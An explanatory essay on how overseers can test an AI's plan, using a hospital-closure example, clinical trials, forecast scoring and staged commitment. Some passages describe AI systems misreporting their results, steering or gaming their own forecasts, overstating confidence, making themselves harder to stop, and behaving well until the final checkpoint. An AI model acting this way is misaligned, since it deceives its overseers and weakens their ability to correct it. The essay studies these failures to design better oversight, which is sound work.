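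The curves crossed later than a simple calculation would suggest. Suppose that surgery kills an extra share $k$ of patients at once and then lowers the yearly death rate from $a$ to $b$. The two groups will have lost equal shares of their patients at time

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-k)}{a-b}$$

In STICH, $k$ was about 0.024, and the median survival times imply that $a$ was about 0.110 and $b$ about 0.086. With these values, the totals should have evened out after about a year. They took more than twice as long, so the benefit of surgery probably built up gradually instead of starting immediately. Someone who had made this calculation beforehand and checked the results at 18 months would have thought that surgery was failing.

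The 2011 results could also have prompted a mistaken decision to stop. By then 36% of the surgical patients and 41% of the others had died, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Velazquez and colleagues thought the trial had been too small and too short to detect a real benefit. Researchers often say this when a treatment they favour narrowly misses its target. But before seeing any results, they had already decided to follow the patients for another five years, so they could not have extended the trial because the results were disappointing.

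Surgery's estimated effect hardly changed over those five years. In 2011 the estimate was a 14% reduction in the death rate, with a plausible range from a 28% reduction to a 4% increase. By 2015 it was a 16% reduction, with a range from 3% to 27%. The larger number of deaths had made the estimate precise enough to show that surgery helped, but the size of the benefit remained uncertain. The best estimate was one death prevented for every 14 people assigned to surgery, though the true number could have been anywhere from 8 to 55.

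An independent committee could have halted the trial before any of this was known. It reviewed the data ten times before the 2011 report, using stopping limits that allow for the false alarms caused by repeated checking.

### What one patient's course cannot show

A bypass patient's medical record can't show what would have happened without the operation. If a patient dies three weeks after surgery, the family may well blame the operation. They would probably be right, but some of the patients who had only medicines also died in the first month. Another patient, alive ten years after surgery, may credit the surgeon. But about 34% of the people assigned to medicines alone survived that long, compared with 41% of those assigned to surgery, so this patient would quite likely have survived anyway.

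The comparison group can't show whether surgery helped a particular patient either, but it lets us estimate the average effect. In the last section, we didn't know how fast a country would have grown without an IMF programme. In STICH, the 602 patients on medicines alone provide a good estimate of how the surgical patients would have done without surgery, because patients were assigned to the two groups at random. The comparison also accounts for the decline expected in most of these patients. A surgical patient whose heart slowly fails over eight years may still have benefited, since similar people on medicines alone tended to die sooner.

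Even in this randomised trial, the groups didn't stay separate. By the end, 119 of the patients assigned to medicines had had a bypass, many because their symptoms had worsened, and 55 of those assigned to surgery never had one. Velazquez and colleagues still counted everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Moving the 119 to the surgical group would have meant comparing people who chose surgery with people who didn't, which would have brought back the selection problem. When they instead sorted patients by the treatment they received in the first year, surgery appeared to lower the death rate by 25% rather than 16%. The larger figure could be closer to the effect of the operation itself, but it is less trustworthy because the selection problem applies to it.

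The average also leaves out who was harmed. About 15 more people died in the first month than would have died with medicines alone, and they didn't benefit from other patients' longer lives. These deaths are easier to justify than the early deaths from a hospital closure, because each patient in STICH had agreed to take the risk and had a chance of the benefit.

### Heart drugs that improved an early sign and raised deaths

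A trial can also show that a treatment does harm even though it looks good at first. After a heart attack, people who have many extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The drugs clearly reduced the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the United States and elsewhere, starting in 1987. The researchers first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded to either continue the drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the early improvement doctors were looking for.

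In April 1989 the trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which in damaged heart muscle can probably set off the deadly rhythms doctors hoped to prevent.

Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the harm. A doctor treating 20 such patients could expect between one and two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. People who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly, so each death would have looked as if it were caused by the disease. Meanwhile, the doctor could see on every patient's heart tracing that the drug was having its intended effect.

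A rule that stops treatments when early signs get worse would have let these drugs continue and might have ended bypass surgery.

### When an overseer can judge as doctors do

Doctors didn't immediately take a growing tumour as proof that treatment had failed, partly because they knew that immune cells could make a dying tumour swell, and tissue samples had confirmed it. But a plausible mechanism is not enough. Doctors who prescribed encainide had one too, and nobody had yet tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. If cancer doctors had known only that immune cells can enlarge a tumour, they could have interpreted every growing tumour as a sign that treatment was working. They needed records of many earlier patients to learn that when a tumour looks larger, the cancer itself is usually growing.

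Someone overseeing an AI may have no such records. The hospital board could at least consult the 22 studies of earlier closures, but if an AI proposes something that nobody has tried, there are no past cases to count. Sometimes the overseer can create them. A health service with 40 similar hospital networks could close departments in 20 of them, chosen by lot, and compare the results with the other 20. A government that wants to replace its whole economic system has no comparable option. (Doctors who take treatment advice from an AI have the further problem of judging its reasons, which a later section covers.)

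Past cases also show how long to wait. Fountoukidis and colleagues found that patients with pseudoprogression typically reached their best response less than three months after the apparent growth, so a second scan within eight weeks is sensible. That deadline would have been far too short for bypass surgery, which still looked worse after two years. If an AI's plan is new, the overseer may have to base the deadline on the AI's own forecast, and a faulty AI could delay its detection by forecasting a late date.

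It also helps to watch a second sign that doesn't simply repeat the first. A patient's strength can hold steady while the scan gets worse, and tumour DNA in the blood can fall while the tumour swells. Waiting times alone are a poor guide after the hospital closures, so the board could also track deaths within 60 days among residents of the areas that lost a department, whether or not they reached a hospital. It could then compare them with deaths in similar areas that kept their departments.

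## Checking a plan's forecasts as it unfolds

An overseer with no past cases to consult can still require the AI to commit to forecasts. Before the hospital board approves the closures, the AI states what results it expects the network to measure at each *checkpoint* (a date set in advance for comparing results with forecasts) and how probable it thinks each result is. At month three, the board can then check whether waits have risen as the AI predicted.

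### Forecasts that a faulty plan would probably miss

A forecast that waits will rise would hardly help, as the board's earlier calculation showed. Suppose the AI instead forecasts that by month three waits will be up by 10 to 20% but ambulances will hand over patients faster than before. It expects faster handovers because it has noticed that ambulances from the six sites bunch together at shift changes. If it is right about the bunching, the ambulance queue should shorten well before the patient queue does. If it has miscounted the beds, the four remaining departments will fill up and ambulance crews will wait longer outside.

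Say that this forecast comes true under 60% of sound plans and 15% of faulty ones. The board starts at 70%, so success changes the odds to

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.60}{0.15} \approx 9.3$$

or about 90% confidence that the plan is sound. If the forecast fails, the second fraction is 0.40/0.85 and confidence drops to about 52%. The table compares this forecast with two others.

| Forecast for month three | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Confidence if it comes true | Confidence if it fails |
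|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits are up | 0.95 | 0.90 | 71% | 54% |
| Waits are up 10–20% and handovers are faster | 0.60 | 0.15 | 90% | 52% |
| Waits are up 14–15% and handovers are faster | 0.08 | 0.02 | 90% | 69% |

The board would usually learn almost nothing from the narrowest forecast, even though it sounds the most impressive, because it will nearly always fail under a sound plan too. If it did come true, it would be just as convincing as the middle one.

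An AI that believes in its plan can estimate how likely various results are if the plan is sound. Someone else should estimate how likely they are if the plan is faulty, by imagining particular faults and working out what each would look like at month three. Past failures can help with this. For example, Limerick's closures went ahead without the extra beds, so they show roughly what to expect if the AI has miscounted the beds.

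Different faults also call for different forecasts. If the AI's real goal is short recorded waits, patients who give up and go home will help it meet that goal, and handovers may well get faster too. The board would need another forecast, of something it cares about and the AI might not, such as how many patients leave without seeing a doctor.

### Scoring the AI's probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a probability and a result into a number, so that an overseer can keep track of how good a forecaster is. The best-known one is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If the AI gives an event probability $f$, its penalty is

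$$(f - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, the network's own planners forecast the same three events as the AI.

| Checkpoint | Event | Did it happen? | AI's forecast | AI's penalty | Planners' forecast | Planners' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Ambulance journeys are less than five minutes longer | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
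| Month 3 | Waits are up 10–20% and handovers are faster | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Month 9 | Waits are below their original level | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.27 | | 0.17 |

The AI expected all three events, and two of them happened. But it was so confident about the one that didn't that its average penalty was slightly higher than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

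A forecaster who wants a low penalty does best by reporting what it really believes. If it believes the probability is $p$ and reports $f$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $f = p$. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

Three results are far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if the AI's probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, it would do this badly or worse 28% of the time. Comparing the AI's score with the planners' is safer than looking at its score alone, because the score also depends on how hard the questions are. For example, if the board already knew that waits would rise, an AI that gave this a 99% chance would get a penalty of only 0.0001 when they did.

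The score measures how well the AI forecasts, so the board still has to judge whether the plan is good. An AI with a wrong goal could perfectly forecast the results of a bad plan.

### Faults that show up later

A faulty plan can meet every early forecast if its fault doesn't show until later. Greece's growth forecast looked accurate for a year before it failed. Similarly, the hospital plan might work well until its first winter, when four departments prove too few.

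Suppose that of 100 such plans, 70 are sound, 25 have a fault that shows by month three, and 5 have a fault that shows only in winter. The 5 with the winter fault will meet the month-three forecast 60% of the time, as often as the sound plans do. If the 25 with the earlier fault meet it only 6% of the time, faulty plans as a whole meet it 15% of the time, as before.

| | Sound | Early fault | Winter fault | Confidence that the plan is sound |
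|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70% |
| Plans that meet one forecast | 42 | 1.5 | 3 | 90% |
| Plans that meet a second, similar forecast | 25.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 93% |

Early successes can't raise the board's confidence that the plan is sound above 93%, because there are 5 plans with winter faults for every 70 sound ones and both kinds pass the early checkpoints. If the board treated the second forecast as fresh evidence, as strong as the first, it would multiply its odds by four again and wrongly reach 97%. To learn more, the board would need to test for the winter problem itself, such as by running a simulation that sends last January's patients to the four departments.

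### Forecasts the AI can influence

If the AI chooses its own forecasts, it can choose easy ones. A forecast that waiting times will rise by between 0 and 60% is almost sure to come true, so the board should give its success almost no weight. The planners can prevent this by choosing the questions and having the AI supply the probabilities.

Steering is harder to prevent, since the AI that makes the forecasts is also running the plan. It could speed up handovers by telling nurses to accept every patient at once and leave them on trolleys in a corridor. The ambulances would leave sooner, but no patient would see a doctor any earlier. Measures that the AI doesn't know about are harder for it to steer, so the board could keep a few secret.

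Rewarding the AI for accurate forecasts can make this worse. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that the argument that honesty gives the best score assumes the forecaster can't affect the event. Even an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an event with an even chance of happening and zero for a certain one. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore prefer waits certain to stay long over waits with an even chance of falling. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed some rules that don't reward it in a simple model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper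 scoring rules*, found that when a forecast affects its own outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally isn't what the forecaster believes.

A forecast can also change events when people act on it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the rise. They propose a *conditional forecast*, which states what will happen if the government acts and what will happen if it doesn't. The hospital AI could likewise give one set of forecasts for carrying on and another for reopening a department at month two, so that the board's decision wouldn't make the forecasts meaningless.

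But the board will see the results of only one option, which gives a dishonest AI a new way to improve its score. Suppose the AI believes that closing two departments has a 50% chance of shortening waits, and that keeping all six open and sharing staff between them has a 10% chance. Its expected penalty is 0.25 if the board closes departments and 0.09 if it shares staff. The AI can lower its expected penalty by claiming that closures have only a 5% chance, so that the board chooses to share staff. Nobody will score the false claim, because the closures never happen.

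*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses two ways around this problem. The board could choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that any false forecast might be tested. But few boards would agree to run a plan they think is bad. The board could also make several forecasters compete, which would give a rival AI a reason to report the true figure for closures.

These results apply to a forecaster whose only goal is a good score. Current AIs may not fit that description, but training one by reinforcement learning on its forecasting scores would make it fit better.

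### Outside shocks and repeated checks

A flu epidemic in month two would raise waiting times whether or not the plan is sound. Suppose that in such a winter only 20% of sound plans and 5% of faulty ones meet the month-three forecast. Missing the forecast would lower the board's confidence that the plan is sound from 70% to 66%, compared with a drop to 52% in a normal winter.

The board therefore has to allow for shocks, but if it decides which ones count after seeing the results, the plan's supporters can find an excuse for every miss. It is better to write the allowance into the forecast, for example by predicting one range for waiting times if flu admissions match last year's and another if they double. The AI could also forecast the difference in waiting times between this network and similar ones nearby, which will have had the same flu season.

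Checking often creates another problem. Say the board compares deaths in the areas that lost a department with deaths in similar areas, and raises the alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With one check, a harmless plan has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, each using all the deaths so far, the chance is about 14%. (It would be 23% if each check used only new deaths. Checks that share data tend to agree, so they provide fewer separate chances of error.)

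The board can bring the total back to 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check. The committee with the power to halt the STICH trial of bypass surgery used limits designed for the same purpose. With a stricter threshold, however, a harmful plan has to do more harm before it triggers the alarm.

Odds offer another way to limit false alarms, and one that doesn't require the board to decide in advance how often to look. Each time a plan misses a forecast like the one for month three, the odds that it is faulty are multiplied by 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1. Each time it meets one, they are multiplied by 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. For a sound plan, the average multiplier is

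$$0.40 \times \frac{0.85}{0.40} + 0.60 \times \frac{0.15}{0.60} = 1$$

so evidence against sound plans doesn't tend to build up. It follows that at most one sound plan in twenty will ever face evidence of 20 to 1 against it, however many checkpoints there are. A board that stopped only at 20 to 1 would rarely stop a good plan, but a bad one could miss three forecasts in a row and still continue. The guarantee also holds only if the board has the probabilities right and each checkpoint adds something new, which the winter fault shows isn't always the case.

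### How well AI forecasts

AI systems are now about as good as professional forecasters on some kinds of public question. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places in the summer.

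The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about a different test. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, arguing that the AIs rely on the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its point has independent support. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that on ForecastBench's market questions, none of the forecasters with enough results to test clearly beat the market price they had been given.

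The hospital board can't assume that this skill carries over to the AI's forecasts about its own plan. No market has a price for next spring's ambulance handovers. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Such questions have a long public record and are answered within months, and the bots had no part in deciding the outcome. A new plan for a hospital network may have none of these advantages.

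AIs have also been much too optimistic about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked a second copy of each model to read the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
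| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done, much as a board would at its checkpoints. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate 49% to 64% of the time, depending on the model and the stage, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer who stopped work whenever the AI's confidence fell would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed almost as often as tasks that were going to fail.

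Asking the second copy to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally, so an overseer could have done as well by subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate. For the other two models, it seemed to help the second copy tell good work from bad, though with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

Agreement between different AIs wasn't good evidence of accuracy either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed on whether they would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

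### Inconsistent forecasts

The board can find some errors before there are any results, because the AI's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that the plan meets its month-three forecast, and a 90% chance that, if the plan meets it, waits will be below their original level by month nine. The chance of both has to be 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If the AI's estimate is 70% when the board asks about both together, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

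In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checks of this kind for AIs whose answers people can't judge directly. They found a chess program that gave opposing assessments of effectively identical positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured an inconsistency by how much guaranteed money someone could make by betting against the forecaster. If an AI gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Across a range of models from 2024, the forecasters that did worst on the check in the hospital example also tended to have the worst Brier scores.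 The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news stories. Other checks tracked accuracy much less closely. For the check that the chances of yes and no add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

Another of their checks detects the mistake made by the voter in the section on market reforms, who grew more confident whether output rose or fell. A forecaster's confidence today must equal the average of what it will be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose the AI is 80% sure that waits will end up lower, and says it will be 90% sure if the month-three forecast succeeds and 85% sure if it fails. A weighted average of 90 and 85 can't be below 85, so the AI is counting both results as evidence that waits will fall. The board should ask for these numbers before it approves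 the plan.

The same principle applies to how forecasts change over time. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether an AI's revisions are predictable from its earlier opinion. They shouldn't be, because a forecaster who can predict which way it will revise an estimate should revise it now. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), AI agents generally expected near-complete success before they began, lowered their forecasts as they worked, and at the end still overestimated how much they had done. An overseer who has seen this pattern a few times can adjust the next initial forecast downward straight away.

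Newer models do very well on the simplest checks, according to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), so those checks no longer help much in telling good forecasters from bad ones. Systems that combine several models can still fail them. In one case from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different models in one system estimated each party's chance of winning the 2026 election for governor of New York, and the chances added up to about 134%. An AI that plans hospital closures might similarly use one model to forecast staffing and another to forecast beds.

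Passing the consistency checks is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, and the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. An AI that believed the network had 80 beds when it had 40 could still make perfectly consistent forecasts.

### Why someone else should measure the results

An AI that reports on its own progress can make a failing plan look like a success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for one stage of training an AI. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, then compared their results with those of a recent method that people had invented and the models had never seen.

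Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but their reports made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate their results, yet Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way people had to check every result.

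Repeated attempts can also produce false successes, the reverse of false alarms. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in one run, it has about a 40% chance of looking good at least once in ten independent runs. A hospital AI could produce a false success from real data by calculating average waits in ten reasonable ways and reporting only the one that met its forecast.

The board can prevent this by deciding before the closures how to calculate each figure and who will do it. The ambulance service could time the handovers, and a statistician who doesn't work for the network could count the deaths. The AI should not be able to edit either record. If the board also wants the AI's analysis, it should ask for every version the AI calculated, because a report with only the most favorable one can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

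## Committing to a plan in stages

Accurate results help the hospital board only if it can still act on them. If the network has already sold the two closed buildings by month three, the board will learn of a failed forecast too late for it to be much use. The board can avoid this by approving the plan in stages, much as the IMF pays out a loan in instalments.

### Dividing up the closures

The board could start with a pilot, closing one department and observing the results before deciding about the other. But a pilot may put too little strain on the network to reveal a fault. If all six departments treat the same number of patients, closing one gives each of the other five 20% more patients, while closing two gives each of the other four 50% more. A network with a few spare beds might cope with the pilot and then fail under the full plan.

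The board can also limit losses by deciding in advance how much money it will lose, or how many extra deaths it will accept, before it stops the plan.

The order of the steps matters too. The network can easily move staff back but can't easily buy back a building, so it could lock the two buildings and wait to sell them until the plan has worked through a winter. If Limerick had added its extra beds before the closures, a half-finished plan would have left the region with more beds instead of more patients on trolleys.

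A board can also approve a plan for a fixed period, such as three months, after which the plan stops unless the board renews it. Normally a plan continues until the board votes to stop it, so a divided or distracted board lets it run. With an expiry date, the same board would stop the plan by failing to act. This is safer only if the plan can be stopped safely partway through. If a hospital network has moved its surgeons but not yet its scanners, an automatic halt could be worse than either finishing the move or never starting it.

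### The value of being able to stop

Keeping a choice open has value if you will know more when you make it, which economists call *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked it out for the development of wild land. An owner can preserve a wilderness now and build on it later, but can't restore it after building. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, even to an owner who doesn't mind risk. According to the OECD, option value arises when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

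Suppose that a sound hospital plan gains 100, in whatever units the board uses to weigh waiting times, money and lives, and that a faulty one loses 250. With a 70% chance that the plan is sound, full commitment is worth

$$0.70 \times 100 - 0.30 \times 250 = -5$$

so the board should turn it down. Now suppose that the board can stop at month three, at a total cost of 30, and that it uses the forecast of slightly longer waits and faster ambulance handovers. That forecast comes true under 60% of sound plans and 15% of faulty ones.

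| What happens | Chance | Result | Chance × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, forecast comes true, board continues | 0.420 | +100 | +42.0 |
| Sound plan, forecast fails, board stops | 0.280 | −30 | −8.4 |
| Faulty plan, forecast comes true, board continues | 0.045 | −250 | −11.3 |
| Faulty plan, forecast fails, board stops | 0.255 | −30 | −7.7 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **about +15** |

With the checkpoint, a plan that the board should otherwise reject becomes worth starting. If the forecast fails, the board should stop, because it is then only 52% confident in the plan. Continuing would be worth 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 250, or about −67, which is worse than the −30 from stopping.

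If a faulty plan loses only 150, the checkpoint no longer helps. Full commitment is worth 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 150 = 25. After a failed forecast, continuing is worth about −19 and stopping is worth −30, so the board should continue whatever the forecast shows. Stopping out of caution after a failed forecast would reduce the plan's value from 25 to 19. With the other numbers unchanged, the checkpoint is useful only if a faulty plan loses more than about 173.

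Lowering the cost of stopping can make the checkpoint useful. If the network keeps the buildings and stopping costs 10 instead of 30, the board should stop after a failed forecast even when a faulty plan loses 150, and the plan's value rises from 25 to 30. A poor forecast makes the checkpoint less useful. If the board stages the riskier plan but checks only whether waits have risen, the plan is worth about −3, hardly better than committing to it outright.

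Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the new information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. This may hold for the board if another network is already trying the same closures. If that network's results were as informative as its own, the board could wait for them and lose nothing on closures when the forecast failed. The riskier plan would then be worth about 31, minus the loss from the delay, instead of 15. Otherwise the board learns nothing by waiting and has to close something to find out whether the forecast is right.

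### Why voters reject reforms they would later support

Economists debated the same choice for whole countries in the 1990s, when governments had to decide whether to reform everything at once, in a "big bang", or step by step. One argument for gradual reform is that people are more willing to start something they can reverse. But the option to reverse a reform is of little value to people who expect to be outvoted on reversing it.

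Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example that shows why. Scaled up to 100 voters, it has 40 people in an industry that a reform will help and 60 in one that it will hurt. Of those 60, 20 will move to the growing industry and gain, but nobody knows which 20. Every winner gains 20 and every loser loses 20. Afterwards 60 people will be better off and would vote to keep the reform. Beforehand, each of the 60 in the shrinking industry has a one in three chance of gaining and a two in three chance of losing, and expects to lose

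$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 20 \approx -6.7$$

They vote against it, and the reform fails 60 to 40. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk, and everyone knows how many people would gain from the reform.

A trial period wouldn't persuade them. They can work out that after the trial, the 20 new winners would join the original 40 and make the reform permanent, leaving the other 40 with their losses.

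Uncertainty can also make voters accept a reform they later regret, but they can repeal it once they see who loses from it. If they reject a good reform, they learn nothing about its effects, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why authoritarian governments in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey had to impose freer trade on businesses that later became its strongest defenders. This explanation is generous to those governments, because a regime that ignores objections will also impose reforms that never become popular.

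The right to reverse a reform is more useful when people doubt whether it will work at all. If it might leave nearly everyone worse off, people can expect the majority to vote with them to end it. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modeled both this doubt and doubt about who will gain, and showed that gradual reforms may be easier to start than reforms made all at once.

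The hospital numbers show when going gradually is worth the delay. Suppose that closing both departments and selling the buildings immediately would raise the cost of stopping at month three from 30 to 60. The gradual plan is better if

$$\text{chance of stopping} \times \text{saving when stopping} > \text{cost of going slowly}$$

The forecast fails 53.5% of the time, so the left side is 0.535 × 30, or about 16. A board nearly sure of the plan would expect to stop less often and would have less reason to go slowly.

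Dewatripont and Roland also argue that a government should order its reforms so that the early ones create support for the later ones. Firms may invest more under gradual reform. If a big bang, in which all the reforms happen at once, will soon reveal whether the whole reform works, a firm has good reason to wait for the result before building a factory. The firm gains less by waiting if each stage reveals only part of the answer. In an earlier version of their paper, Dewatripont and Roland add that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse.

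Winning supporters in the first stage makes a plan harder to stop. That helps a reformer who is sure of the plan, but it should worry an overseer who is still testing it, because staging is supposed to keep the plan easy to stop. An AI that arranged its plan so that the first stage won over the nurses' union and the mayor might be following good advice on reform, but it would also be making itself harder to stop. People who benefit early may also turn against the plan, as they did in Russia when the next reform threatened their profits.

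### Plans that don't divide well

Some plans work only as a whole. In a 1996 article, Dewatripont and Roland returned to the choice between big bang and gradual reform, taking into account how reforms depend on each other. Fernandez and Rodrik's model contains a simple example of the difficulty, in which workers have to pay for training before they find out how much changing industries would cost them.

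Suppose training costs 5 and moving turns out to cost anywhere from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely. If a reform raises pay in the growing industry by 24, then 60% of the workers who train will find it worth moving, and they will gain 12 on average after paying to move. Training is therefore worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is more than it costs, so everyone trains. If the government tries half the reform first and pay rises by 12, training is worth only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so nobody trains or moves. A government that treated this as a pilot would conclude that workers don't respond to higher pay, although most of them would have responded to the full reform.

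Other plans work only if people believe they will be finished. Suppose moving house to work at one of the four remaining departments would cost a nurse €6,000 and then leave her €4,000 a year better off. She gains if the closures last two years and loses if the board reverses them after one. If enough nurses stay where they are, the four departments will be short of staff and the plan will miss its forecasts, so the board's caution will have caused the failure it was meant to prevent. Fernandez and Rodrik found the same problem with voters, who will sometimes reject a temporary reform they would have accepted as a permanent one.

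The board could offer to pay the nurses' moving costs whatever it decides later. It would have to pay early or sign a contract, because a promise to compensate people is easy to break once the plan no longer depends on their support. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that a majority may break such a promise after a reform has passed.

Staging helps least when a plan's first step does permanent harm. If a department closes and a patient dies on the longer ambulance journey, reopening the department doesn't undo the death. Most of the extra deaths from bypass surgery came in the first month, and a surgeon can't test the operation by doing only part of it. In such cases an overseer can expose fewer people to the first stage, as a small trial does, but can't make that stage reversible for them.

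### Reluctance to stop a failing plan

A checkpoint is useless if the people in charge won't stop when they should. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to act as a manager dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got the first sum, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had done and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million, compared with roughly $8–9 million in the other groups.

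Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. Some later experiments failed to find it, but Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research in 2012 and found that people responsible for the original decision did tend to invest more in it.

Carrying on after bad news isn't always a mistake, as the plan with a loss of 150 shows. Only the cost of each option from now on matters. If the hospital network has already spent 20 of the 30 it costs to stop, that 20 is gone whether the board stops or continues, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The board could give the renewal decision to members who didn't vote for the plan, since people in Staw's experiment who had inherited a failure invested much less in it.

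### A staged test for a company that wants to pass

The party whose plan is under review also has interests. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a company that wants approval for a new antibiotic but doesn't know how well the drug works. The company can run up to four trials with up to 200 patients each and give up after any of them. The regulator sees every result.

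The regulator wants to know whether the drug cures more than 50% of patients. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and approves the drug if the score reaches 20. In effect, it multiplies the score by about 1.46 for each patient who recovers and by about 0.54 for each one who doesn't. This limits false alarms, as the hospital board's running odds do. A drug that cures exactly half of its patients has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the company arranges its trials.

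Staging helps because the company can risk less money at first. Approval is worth $240 million to the company. A trial with 200 patients costs about $62 million, while a single trial with 800 would cost about $102 million. In simulations of a drug that cured 65% of patients, the staged system produced over 35% more benefit to society than a single trial, even when both had the best possible subsidy. In one staged case, the subsidy added only about 5.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the staging.

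That is good evidence that staging can prevent wrong stops, but little evidence about wrong continuations, because the simulated drug was a good one and the formula for society's benefit doesn't subtract anything when a bad drug passes. A drug's score also tends to fall unless it cures more than about 62% of patients, so a modest improvement that cured 60% would usually fail despite beating the benchmark.

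The test discourages companies from applying with a drug that they know is useless. Such a company would have at most a 5% chance of winning $240 million, an expected value of at most $12 million, and even the smallest trial would cost about $49 million. An AI that proposes hospital closures has nothing comparable to lose. If it loses nothing when a plan is rejected, it can keep submitting plans until a bad one is approved.

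### An AI that waits for the last checkpoint

The drug company in Artola Velasco and colleagues' paper can't hide how good its drug is, because it doesn't know this itself and every trial result goes to the regulator. An AI with a wrong goal, however, could know about the checkpoints and behave well until the board can no longer stop it.

Suppose that all the faulty plans come from such an AI, so that they meet the month-three forecast 60% of the time, just as sound plans do. The board then learns nothing from the result, so its confidence stays at 70%, and with a possible loss of 250 the plan is again worth −5. If the board stops whenever the forecast fails, as it should with an ordinary fault, the plan is worth −15, because the board loses value by stopping many sound plans and is no more likely to stop a faulty one.

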